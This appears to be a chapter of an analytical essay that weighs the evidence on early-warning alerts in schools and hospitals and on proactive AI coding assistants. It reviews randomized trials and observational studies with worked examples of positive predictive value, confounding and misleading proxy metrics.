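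The analysis included only districts that logged in at least once a year, so lack of use doesn't explain the weak result. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what help students got. The help that followed a red label could have ranged from nothing to weekly tutoring.

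Perdomo and colleagues also argue that finding the students at risk was not the hard part. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Among the 11 percent of students whom this model ranked as most at risk, 68 percent graduated on time. When the model also included data on individual students, the figure was 61 percent. If help adds 5 percentage points to each student's chance of graduating, helping the students on either list would raise the state's graduation rate by 0.55 points.

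Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Staff at those schools hardly needed software to know that many of their students were in trouble. Officials could instead use alerts about whole schools to direct money to smaller classes or better buildings, which Perdomo described to The Markup (2023) as "a much more actionable way" to improve graduation.

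This argument assumes that help works equally well for the students on both lists, which the study couldn't test. A list based on schools also misses struggling students in good schools. The pattern depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, so the researchers warn against assuming it holds in places like New York City.

### Trials in high schools

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial of a more complete program. It gave schools a seven-step process in which a team of staff reviews the data, assigns help to students and checks on their progress. Of 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, 37 started the program in 2014 and 36 continued as usual for a year. The trial covered 37,671 students in their first or second year.

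| Outcome after one year | With the program | Without it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of class time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The first two results are real benefits, and they are much better evidence than Purdue's because the trial assigned schools at random. But the share of students who were short of credits didn't change. Perhaps most of the students who avoided failing a course would have had enough credits anyway. The trial ended too early to measure graduation.

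It's also unclear how the program reduced absences. Nearly all the schools carried out the seven steps poorly. They reviewed their data no more often than the other schools and offered no more kinds of help. Having a team responsible for students at risk may have been enough to make staff follow up on absences.

Evidence for ESSA, a registry that schools use to choose programs, rates the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) "strong" based on its result for absence. A principal who wants to raise graduation could easily mistake that rating for evidence that the program does so. Perdomo and colleagues mention another trial, in 41 schools over two years, that reached similar conclusions.

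An alert can also go straight to parents. In 2021 Peter Bergman and Eric Chan published a trial of automated weekly texts to parents about missed assignments, low grades and missed classes at 22 middle and high schools in West Virginia. The texts reduced course failures by 28 percent and raised class attendance by 12 percent. More students stayed enrolled, but state test scores didn't change.

These texts gave parents facts copied from the school's records, with no prediction involved. Parents often didn't have this information, since a teenager may not want to mention a missed assignment, and they can ask about it the same evening. The program in the 73 schools reduced the share of students who failed a course by about a fifth, but it needed staff teams, training and site visits, while automated texts cost very little.

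### Georgia State's alerts and the MAAPS trial

Georgia State is probably the university best known for early alerts. In its publicity, the university says that its software checks for some 800 warning signs and that the alerts lead to tens of thousands of advising meetings a year. Higher Ed Dive describes data-mining software as one key to a 22-point rise in the university's graduation rate over ten years. Counts of alerts and meetings measure volume, and the rise in the graduation rate includes the effect of everything else that changed in those years.

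Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a large trial that Georgia State led at 11 public universities, is better evidence. In *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023) followed 10,037 students for six years, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Half of the students, chosen at random, got an additional advisor's help with planning their degree and prompt contact when an alert suggested trouble. Most of these advisors started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual number.

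Across all 11 universities, 70 percent of students in each group graduated. At Georgia State, 68 percent of students who received the intensive advising graduated, compared with 61 percent of the others (p = 0.018). The advising had no significant effect on graduation at any other university.

If the program had no effect at any of the 11 universities, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least one had a p-value that low. The Georgia State result is more believable than this suggests, because Georgia State was the only university to continue the program for six years instead of three. But the trial measured only the effect of adding intensive advising to a system that was already proactive, so it can't show how much of the earlier 22-point rise came from alerts.

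Georgia State's advisors didn't contact students more often than advisors elsewhere did, so no one could have told from a count of contacts which university's program worked. Rossman and colleagues attribute the program's success to the quality of its alerts and support. Students there also had a single advisor. Eight of the other universities added a second one, and some students didn't understand the new advisor's role. At four universities, a third to a half of the students hadn't met that advisor in person after two years.

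Even a program that works can involve many interactions for each additional student who graduates. Georgia State's advisors logged about 22 interactions per student over four years, or 10,600 in total. If the 7-point effect is accurate, about 34 additional students graduated, one for every 300 or so interactions. That may be an excellent use of advisors' time, since a degree is worth a lot, but nobody could have estimated the number of additional graduates from the interaction count alone.

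The gain was also concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose by 15 percentage points, compared with 1 point for everyone else. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited more partly because they got more advising. But Black students averaged 23 interactions, compared with 21 for other students, which seems too small a difference to explain much of the gap.

The University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities behind the trial, highlights in *Proactive Advising* that five of the 11 campuses had positive results after three years. If the program had no effect anywhere, about half of the campuses would still have slightly positive results by chance. Three of the five results were statistically significant, which is stronger evidence, but after six years only Georgia State had a significant increase in its graduation rate.

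In the 2019 survey, students who had the intensive advising were more satisfied, rating their advising 4.1 on average, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Only about 8 percent of students answered, and their ratings did not indicate whether more students would graduate.

### When an alert helps

Most of these results fit the rule that an alert helps when the recipient didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Parents in West Virginia usually met both conditions. Counselors in Wisconsin's poorest schools may have met neither, because they could already see that many students were struggling and couldn't change their schools' budgets or the students' family incomes.

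An alert's usefulness can depend on who receives it. According to e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, the four best predictors in Course Signals' online data were logins, completed assignments, grades and participation in discussions. An instructor with 15 students probably notices all of these without software, but one with 400 can't.

The rule is only a plausible reading of a few studies, and the results from the 73 high schools don't fit it well. Staff there could presumably already see who was absent, yet absences fell, so people may sometimes need an alert to act on what they already know.

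A more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily make an alert more useful. As with Meta's Instagram notifications, the people a model ranks highest aren't always the ones who would gain most. Suppose one student has a 60 percent chance of dropping out, mainly because of night shifts worked to support a family, and tutoring would lower it only to 59 percent. Another has a 30 percent chance because of a single math course, and tutoring would lower it to 15 percent. A list sorted by risk would put the first student at the top.

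A school needs a randomized trial to find out which students would gain most, but it can check much more easily whether alerts give people new information. It can ask counselors to name the students they are worried about before they see the system's list. If they name 45 of the 50 students on the list, the system adds at most five names, however accurate it is. The school can then record what the counselors did for those five.

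A personal assistant's alerts can differ in the same way. Someone who is behind on rent gains little from an accurate forecast that money will be tight this month. A warning that a free trial will turn into an $80 subscription tomorrow is more likely to help, because the user has probably forgotten the trial and can cancel in a minute.

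## Early-warning systems in hospitals

Hospital alerts usually go to a doctor or nurse, much as school alerts go to a teacher or counselor. But hospitals learn sooner than schools do whether an alert helped, because most patients recover or die within weeks. Researchers have tested several hospital systems in randomized trials that counted deaths.

### How a score becomes an alert

Many of these systems look for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to 4 percent higher mortality. A warning typically reaches staff in four steps.

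1. A program collects data from the patient's electronic record, such as blood pressure, test results and nurses' notes. At Duke University's hospitals, a system that looks for any kind of deterioration does this every 20 minutes, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.
2. A model turns the data into a risk score. Duke's model predicts whether the patient will get worse in the next 12 hours.
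3. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts someone, for instance with a pop-up when a doctor opens the record.
4. That person checks the patient and decides whether to order tests or treatment.

Hospitals commonly report how many alerts fired (a volume metric) and how many of them staff acknowledged or overrode (response metrics). Staff acknowledge an alert by clicking to confirm they have seen it, and override it by dismissing it without doing what it recommends.

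Time to treatment is a closer measure of user benefit than message, reply or usage counts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department when staff had alerts, compared with about 60 percent when they did not. But a hospital could also speed up treatment by giving antibiotics to nearly everyone, including people with no infection. Deaths are the hardest outcome to misread, but they are rare enough that a trial needs tens of thousands of patients.

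### The Epic sepsis model, per 1,000 hospital stays

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals and published the results in 2021. The table gives their counts per 1,000 stays, treating a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

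| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 |

The model flagged 181 patients and 22 of them had sepsis, so its positive predictive value was 12 percent. Staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed 44 of the 66 patients who had it.

The count of eight is favorable because it treats a whole hospital stay as one prediction. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the researchers' estimates for two ways of using the score. If the system alerted once per patient, when the score first passed the threshold, staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one case of sepsis. If they reevaluated patients every time the score was high, to find those who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, they would have to evaluate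 109 per case.

A correct alert does not help if the doctor has already started treatment. Of the 22 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, about 17 got timely antibiotics anyway. That leaves about 5 whom the alert might have helped, or one for every 38 patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

Including the 44 missed patients makes the comparison worse. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 percent of them got timely antibiotics, so about 18 did not. The model therefore flagged about 39 percent of the sepsis patients whom doctors treated promptly but only 21 percent of those they didn't, whereas a hospital would want it to flag a larger share of the second group.

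One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the model's reported accuracy as 87 percent overall, 63 percent using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to measure how often the model ranks a sicker patient above a healthier one, in which case guessing would score 50 percent.

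Epic disputed the Michigan study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's more favorable analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Results also vary a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with ranking scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The score in the Michigan study was 0.63.

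### Why most alerts are false alarms

When a problem is rare, most of a fairly good model's alerts can still be false. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three numbers: the share of patients who have the problem, the share of those patients whom the model flags (its sensitivity), and the share of patients without the problem whom it does not flag (its specificity).

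PPV = sensitivity × share with the problem / (sensitivity × share with the problem + (1 − specificity) × share without it)

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 60 of them and 90 others, so 40 percent of its alerts are right. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 12 of them and 98 others, so 11 percent are right. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote 40 percent to a hospital where only 11 percent of alerts will be right.

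### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients, across 227,091 visits at four health systems.

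The new version was clearly better. Its ranking scores were between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When thresholds were set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. The table converts the new version's results to counts per 1,000 visits.

| Health system | Sepsis cases | Found | Missed | Patients flagged | Flagged per case found |
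|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | About 190 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | About 150 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 14 | About 80 | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | About 55 | 5 |

The Michigan row is similar to the 2021 result on false alarms, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one includes emergency visits. The row also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model found. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is ready, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a reliable score was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, or about 18 per 1,000 visits. With them included, the model found 25 of roughly 59 cases per 1,000 visits.

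The counts above again use one prediction per visit. To identify each patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The definition of sepsis can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. A patient counts as a case only if they showed signs of organ damage and staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone without sepsis, the alert may count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

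Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether version 2 saves lives.

### Judging TREWS by the alerts that doctors confirmed

Some of the most widely cited evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that followed a fixed rule. Clinicians review each TREWS alert and either confirm that they suspect sepsis or dismiss the alert.

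In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on five hospitals where TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients. They studied the 6,877 sepsis patients whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for how patients presented and how ill they were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. This implies death rates of about 14 percent in the confirmed group and 18 percent in the other.

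This study is a responder comparison in which the responders are clinicians. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and nobody randomized the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the alerts do nothing and that 1,000 equally ill patients arrive on two kinds of shift.

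| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Alerts confirmed within three hours | 80% | 30% |
| Patients who die | 12% | 20% |

Of the 550 patients with a confirmed alert, 78 (14.2 percent) die, compared with 82 of the other 450 (18.2 percent). Confirmed alerts seem to prevent 4 deaths per 100 patients, but the whole difference comes from busy staff being slower at everything. Adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't remove the difference, because they were equally ill. Real shifts probably differ less than the ones in this example, so staffing is more likely to explain part of the TREWS result than all of it.

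Harder cases could explain some of the rest. A doctor will quickly confirm an alert about a patient with a high fever and an obvious wound infection. The doctor may reasonably doubt an alert about an elderly, confused patient with no fever, and that patient may die because the infection is hard to find. Both patients can have the same blood pressure and test results, so the record may not show which one was harder to diagnose.

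The comparison could also understate the benefit. If clinicians respond fastest to patients who look close to death, the confirmed group will include more people who were going to die. A companion study by Henry and colleagues found that patients with promptly confirmed alerts got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner, after similar adjustments. Earlier antibiotics are a plausible way for TREWS to save lives, but the earlier orders may partly reflect how busy the doctors were, since a doctor with time to confirm an alert also has time to order antibiotics.

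TREWS may well work. Estimating how much would require flagged patients whose doctors never saw the alert.

### Accurate alerts that did not help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) included a comparison group without visible alerts. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, has no obvious symptoms and staff often miss it, so an alert seems like a simple way to improve care. At six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, software checked patients' blood tests and randomly assigned 6,030 adults with the condition to two groups. For one group, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or other clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the other, the software logged an alert but showed it to nobody.

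Silent alerts are useful to any deployer because they identify the people in the holdout group who would have received a message. The trial can then leave out everyone for whom the system had no message.

The alerts changed care a little, but patients did no better. Staff recorded the condition for 70 percent of patients with alerts and 63 percent of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38 percent and 35 percent, respectively. Within two weeks, 21.3 percent of patients with alerts and 20.9 percent of those without had died, needed dialysis or lost more kidney function (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

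False alarms can't explain the failure. The software was detecting a condition from blood tests, not predicting one, and it wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having it, because of laboratory errors. Its positive predictive value was therefore about 99.8 percent, far above that of any sepsis model.

Overall, 8.9 percent of patients died in each group, but the results at the two hospitals that didn't train doctors were worrying. There, 15.6 percent of patients with alerts died (59 patients), compared with 8.6 percent of those without (33 patients). At the four teaching hospitals, patients with alerts died slightly less often, though that difference could easily be due to chance. An outside board reviewed the data four times during the trial but didn't look at each hospital separately.

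Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, medicines, visits from kidney specialists or the number of other alerts staff were getting could explain the deaths, and found that none did. Alerts may have distracted staff from more important problems, or made them feel they had to act.

At face value, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and the 8.6 percent rate without alerts matches these hospitals' earlier record. However, the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be grouped in many ways, and at least one grouping will often show a striking difference by chance. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis for further research, which seems right, but it is strong enough that informational alerts should not be assumed to be harmless. The trial went ahead without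 patients' consent on that assumption.

A pop-up that only names a problem may give staff too little to act on, so Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) added recommended steps to a kidney injury alert. They tested it in a trial with 2,208 patients in Nanjing, China, reported in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. Staff diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but kidney function and other outcomes didn't improve.

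*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Patients with alerts were less likely to have their kidney injury get worse but more likely to have dialysis. More dialysis could mean that doctors treated serious cases sooner or that they treated some patients unnecessarily.

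### Sepsis alerts in Saudi hospitals

Until recently, randomized trials of sepsis alerts were too small to show much. The combined results of seven of them, with 3,409 sepsis patients in total, showed 16 percent lower odds of death with alerts, but were consistent with anything from 40 percent lower to 18 percent higher odds.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi et al., 2024) reports a far larger trial, run at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The sepsis alert fired when a patient had two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It used no machine learning. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who had training and were expected to acknowledge it and record what they did.

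The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with silent alerts and switches to visible ones at a randomly chosen time. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients. With visible alerts, 3.2 percent died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent with silent ones, but after adjustment the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15 percent (interval 7 to 23 percent).

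Such a reversal can happen because most of the data from wards with visible alerts came from the later months, when the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital. At admission, 11.8 percent of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent of patients on other wards.

This can hide a benefit. Suppose that 2.5 percent of patients without alerts die in the first year and 3.5 percent in the second, and that alerts cut the risk by 15 percent in both years.

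| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First-year patients | 8,000 (2.5% die) | 2,000 (2.1% die) |
| Second-year patients | 2,000 (3.5% die) | 8,000 (3.0% die) |
| Deaths among all 10,000 | 270 (2.7%) | About 280 (2.8%) |

The totals make the alerts look slightly harmful because most patients with alerts came in the year with worse outcomes. Comparing patients within each year shows the benefit.

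The adjusted estimate is therefore more believable than the raw one, but it depends on the researchers having correctly modeled how mortality would have changed without the alerts, which is hard to do in a pandemic. If their model overestimates how dangerous the later months were, the adjusted estimate will overstate how many deaths the alerts prevented.

Even after adjustment, some other outcomes were worse with visible alerts. The odds of needing emergency resuscitation were 24 percent higher, the odds of starting dialysis were 20 percent higher, and the odds of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30 percent higher. These events were less common than the alerts, and some of the differences may be due to chance or further effects of the pandemic. The higher odds of gut infection fit with the alerts having led to more antibiotic use, since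 81 percent of flagged patients on wards with visible alerts got new antibiotics, compared with 72 percent on the other wards.

If the 15 percent figure is right, screening about 206 patients prevents one death, which would be an excellent result for three measurements that nurses already take. I consider this moderately good evidence that the alerts saved lives, though weaker than the size of the trial suggests.

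### Passing on what nurses have noticed

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the patient's blood pressure falls. They then check on the patient more often and write more notes. The CONCERN system, developed by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues, looks for these changes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system takes into account how often and when nurses assess a patient, and produces a simple hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

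In a year-long trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays. In units with the early-warning system, 0.55 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the other units. NEJM Journal Watch converts this to one death prevented for every 250 patients. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that stays were 11.2 percent shorter and the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower. The figure for deaths is adjusted, and the raw rates imply a 42 percent reduction.

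The CONCERN trial is the strongest evidence here that an early warning can save lives, because it assigned units at random and its raw and adjusted results agree. Its main weakness is that it had only 74 units, so a few unusually good ones in the CONCERN group could have considerably affected the result, even with 60,000 patients. Staff also knew which units had the system. An effect this large from a score alone is surprising, so a third health system should test the system before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

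The trial also shows that a plausible proxy can be misleading. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the study plan, lists unexpected transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the system should reduce. The risk of such a transfer instead rose by about 25 percent. But fewer patients died, so staff most likely moved people to intensive care who would otherwise have stayed too long on an ordinary ward. A hospital measuring only transfers would have concluded that CONCERN was harming patients.

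### Alert fatigue and overrides

Alert fatigue means that people disregard even important alerts because they get so many. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to fatigue.

But a low response rate isn't enough to show fatigue. Staff may have ignored the alerts since the first week because most were wrong, or because the patients were already on antibiotics. Fatigue would mean staff respond less as the number of alerts rises, even though the alerts are just as accurate. A hospital could test for it by sending fewer alerts to some randomly chosen wards, while still sending every ward the most serious ones, and comparing how staff respond to those.

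Overriding an alert can also be the right response. At Michigan, 88 percent of the patients whom Epic's first model flagged didn't have sepsis, so a doctor with perfect judgment would have dismissed 88 percent of the alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert without looking would have had an override rate only 12 points higher. Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians using TREWS evaluated 89 percent of alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those. The evaluation rate is more reassuring than the confirmation rate because it shows that clinicians looked at most of the alerts.

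Somebody has to review overrides to learn which were mistakes. Nanji and colleagues did this in 2014 for alerts about outpatient prescriptions. Clinicians had overridden 53 percent of 157,483 alerts, and the reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample appropriate. That share varied widely between types of alert.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% |
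| Drug or dose is unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Per 1,000 alerts of each type, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 60 allergy warnings and almost 690 kidney warnings. A dashboard of override rates would not show this difference, because clinicians overrode both types at about the same rate. The hospital should send fewer allergy warnings, perhaps by removing outdated allergies from its records. It should keep the kidney warnings and find out why clinicians dismiss them.

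High acknowledgement rates are just as hard to interpret. In the Saudi trial, nurses acknowledged 73 percent of alerts and doctors 72 percent, but acknowledging alerts was part of their job. A hospital can also raise the rate to 100 percent by blocking the screen until someone acknowledges the alert.

### What the more successful systems had in common

Accuracy doesn't explain why some systems worked and others didn't. The kidney alert was almost never wrong but didn't help patients on average, while the Saudi alert relied on three crude signs and probably saved lives. Staff in both trials had some training, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

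Two other differences fit the results better. The first is whether a good treatment exists. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and starting early helps. Wilson and colleagues note that kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it sooner may not know what to do. The lack of a general treatment would also explain why the recommended steps in Nanjing changed care without improving outcomes.

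The second, as in schools, is whether the alert tells its recipient something new. Epic's first model and CONCERN both pick up hospital staff's suspicions. Epic's model largely told doctors what they already suspected, while CONCERN passes nurses' worries to doctors who may have been away from the ward for hours.

Both explanations are tentative, because none of the trials randomly varied the treatment or the recipient. The kidney trial doesn't fit the second explanation perfectly, because the alert didn't help even though doctors often hadn't noticed the condition. An alert may need to provide new information to help, but that alone may not be enough.

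Staff also need the means to act on warnings. Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial enthusiastically, would add intensive-care beds before adopting a system like CONCERN. A hospital whose intensive-care beds are full could get the same hourly scores from the software but have nowhere to move the patients it identifies.

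## Trials and field studies of AI assistants that speak first

Most of the trials described so far tested messages that people had written in advance or alerts based on a risk score. Studies of assistants that write their own messages and decide when to send them are newer and much smaller. Some count how often people accept the help, others collect ratings or ask people whether they worked faster, and a few measure the work itself.

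To learn whether an assistant should speak first, researchers need to compare a version that does with an otherwise identical version that waits for a request. If they compare it with no assistant, or with a weaker one, they can't separate the benefit of speaking first from the benefit of having a good assistant.

### Programming in the lab

Programming suits such studies because a computer can check whether code works. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a chat assistant that reads a programmer's code and offers suggestions when the programmer pauses or the program fails. Sixty-five students each wrote code for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, in random order.

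| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suggestions | 18 points | 90% |
| Suggestions that students could preview in their own code | 12 points | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12 points | 47% |

All three versions significantly increased the amount of working code. The standard errors are 5 to 6 points, so the differences in output between the versions could easily be due to chance. The difference in preference between the frequent version and the other two is much harder to attribute to chance. A team that measured only output would have had little reason to avoid the frequent version, although half of its users preferred the chatbot. Preference matters because people who switch an assistant off stop benefiting from it.

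The frequent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three. Its instructions also gave the model less guidance, so students may have disliked the quality of the suggestions as well as their number. Students with the frequent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the standard version (9.5 vs. 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 vs. 3.1). These differences weren't statistically significant, but they show how a count of opened suggestions could favor the version that people found annoying.

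Students could also press a button to accept or delete a suggestion. Across the study they accepted 69 and deleted 6, an acceptance rate of 92 percent. That rate is almost meaningless, because people usually ignore a suggestion they don't want instead of deleting it.

The study's main weakness is that the ordinary chatbot couldn't see the students' code. One student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Students could also press a button to request suggestions from the proactive assistant, and with the standard version they did so almost twice per task. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the assistant's ability to read the code, and would have remained if it had never spoken first.

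In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison. Eighteen students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of the same assistant for each program. The first version answered only when the student asked. The second also sent messages and edited the code without being asked. The third did the same but showed what it was doing, with its own cursor and a bubble with notes such as "Writing code..."

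| | Answers only | Speaks first | Speaks first and shows its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to take in a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Disruption, as rated from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Students took in the assistant's responses much faster when it spoke first, perhaps because the responses concerned something they had just done. But they also found this version far more disruptive, and the time they needed to finish a program didn't differ significantly between versions, averaging about 17 minutes.

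Pu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that proactive help increases efficiency, and several students said they felt more productive. The completion times don't support that conclusion. Students had about 16 exchanges with the assistant per program, so saving 15 seconds on each should have saved four minutes if nothing else had changed. Either they had more exchanges when the assistant spoke first, or they lost the time elsewhere, for instance getting back to what they were doing. With only 18 students, the study could also have missed a real saving in completion time.

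The assistant stepped in 398 times without a request. Students used 53 percent of these interventions and ignored 35 percent. The other 12 percent were disruptions, in which a student stopped to look, found nothing useful and dismissed or undid the assistant's work. Interventions after a student ran the program had a 67 percent success rate, among the highest. Idle students were often thinking hard, but the assistant also stepped in at those times because they were assumed to have attention to spare.

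Some drawbacks of the help wouldn't appear in the completion times. Several students worried that they didn't fully understand the code they had ended up with. This hardly matters in a 17-minute exercise, but it could add hours of work if somebody has to change the program a month later.

Both studies used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A current assistant would make much better suggestions, which should increase the benefit, but even an excellent suggestion can interrupt someone who is thinking.

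### Five days with professional developers

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied professional developers working on their own projects instead of set exercises. In May and June 2025, JetBrains added unrequested suggestions about code quality to one of its code editors, and fifteen developers used the feature for five working days. The study had no comparison group.

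The assistant offered help at three moments, and the developers responded very differently to each:

- After a commit, when a developer has just saved a finished set of changes, they opened 52 percent of 155 suggestions.
- After they had given the AI a vague instruction, they opened 46 percent of 35.
- After they had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31 percent of 39 and actively dismissed 62 percent.

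Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial. This is plausible and fits the lab results, but the assistant also offered a different kind of help at each moment. After a commit, it offered to review finished work. After a rejected edit, it offered more AI help to a developer whom the AI had just disappointed, and one participant compared these offers to advertising. To separate the effect of timing from that of content, researchers would have to make the same offer at randomly chosen moments.

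The share of suggestions that developers opened stayed about the same over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the feature kept its value. But the number of computers where people used it fell from 18 to 8, so the rate may have stayed steady only because the least interested people left, as can happen with Muse's retention.

In the final survey, 66 percent of the 15 developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, and 60 percent said the suggestions made tasks easier to finish. Only 27 percent found the suggestions reliable, and 47 percent felt comfortable accepting them. Because the sample is so small, the share of similar developers who would report a speedup could be from about 40 to 90 percent.

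Even if every developer had reported a speedup, this wouldn't show that they worked faster, because each had to guess how long the same work would have taken without the suggestions. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. People may also notice the minutes a good suggestion saves more than the seconds they spend dismissing bad ones. A speedup also wouldn't show that the code was better, which was the purpose of the feature. The study can't show whether code quality improved because JetBrains, for privacy reasons, didn't collect the developers' code.

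The developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a proactive suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had requested. These times ran from when the suggestion appeared until the developer pressed "Accept" or "Copy", so they left out any later testing and repair. One developer had to undo changes that had "messed up the code file" and paste the suggestions in by hand.

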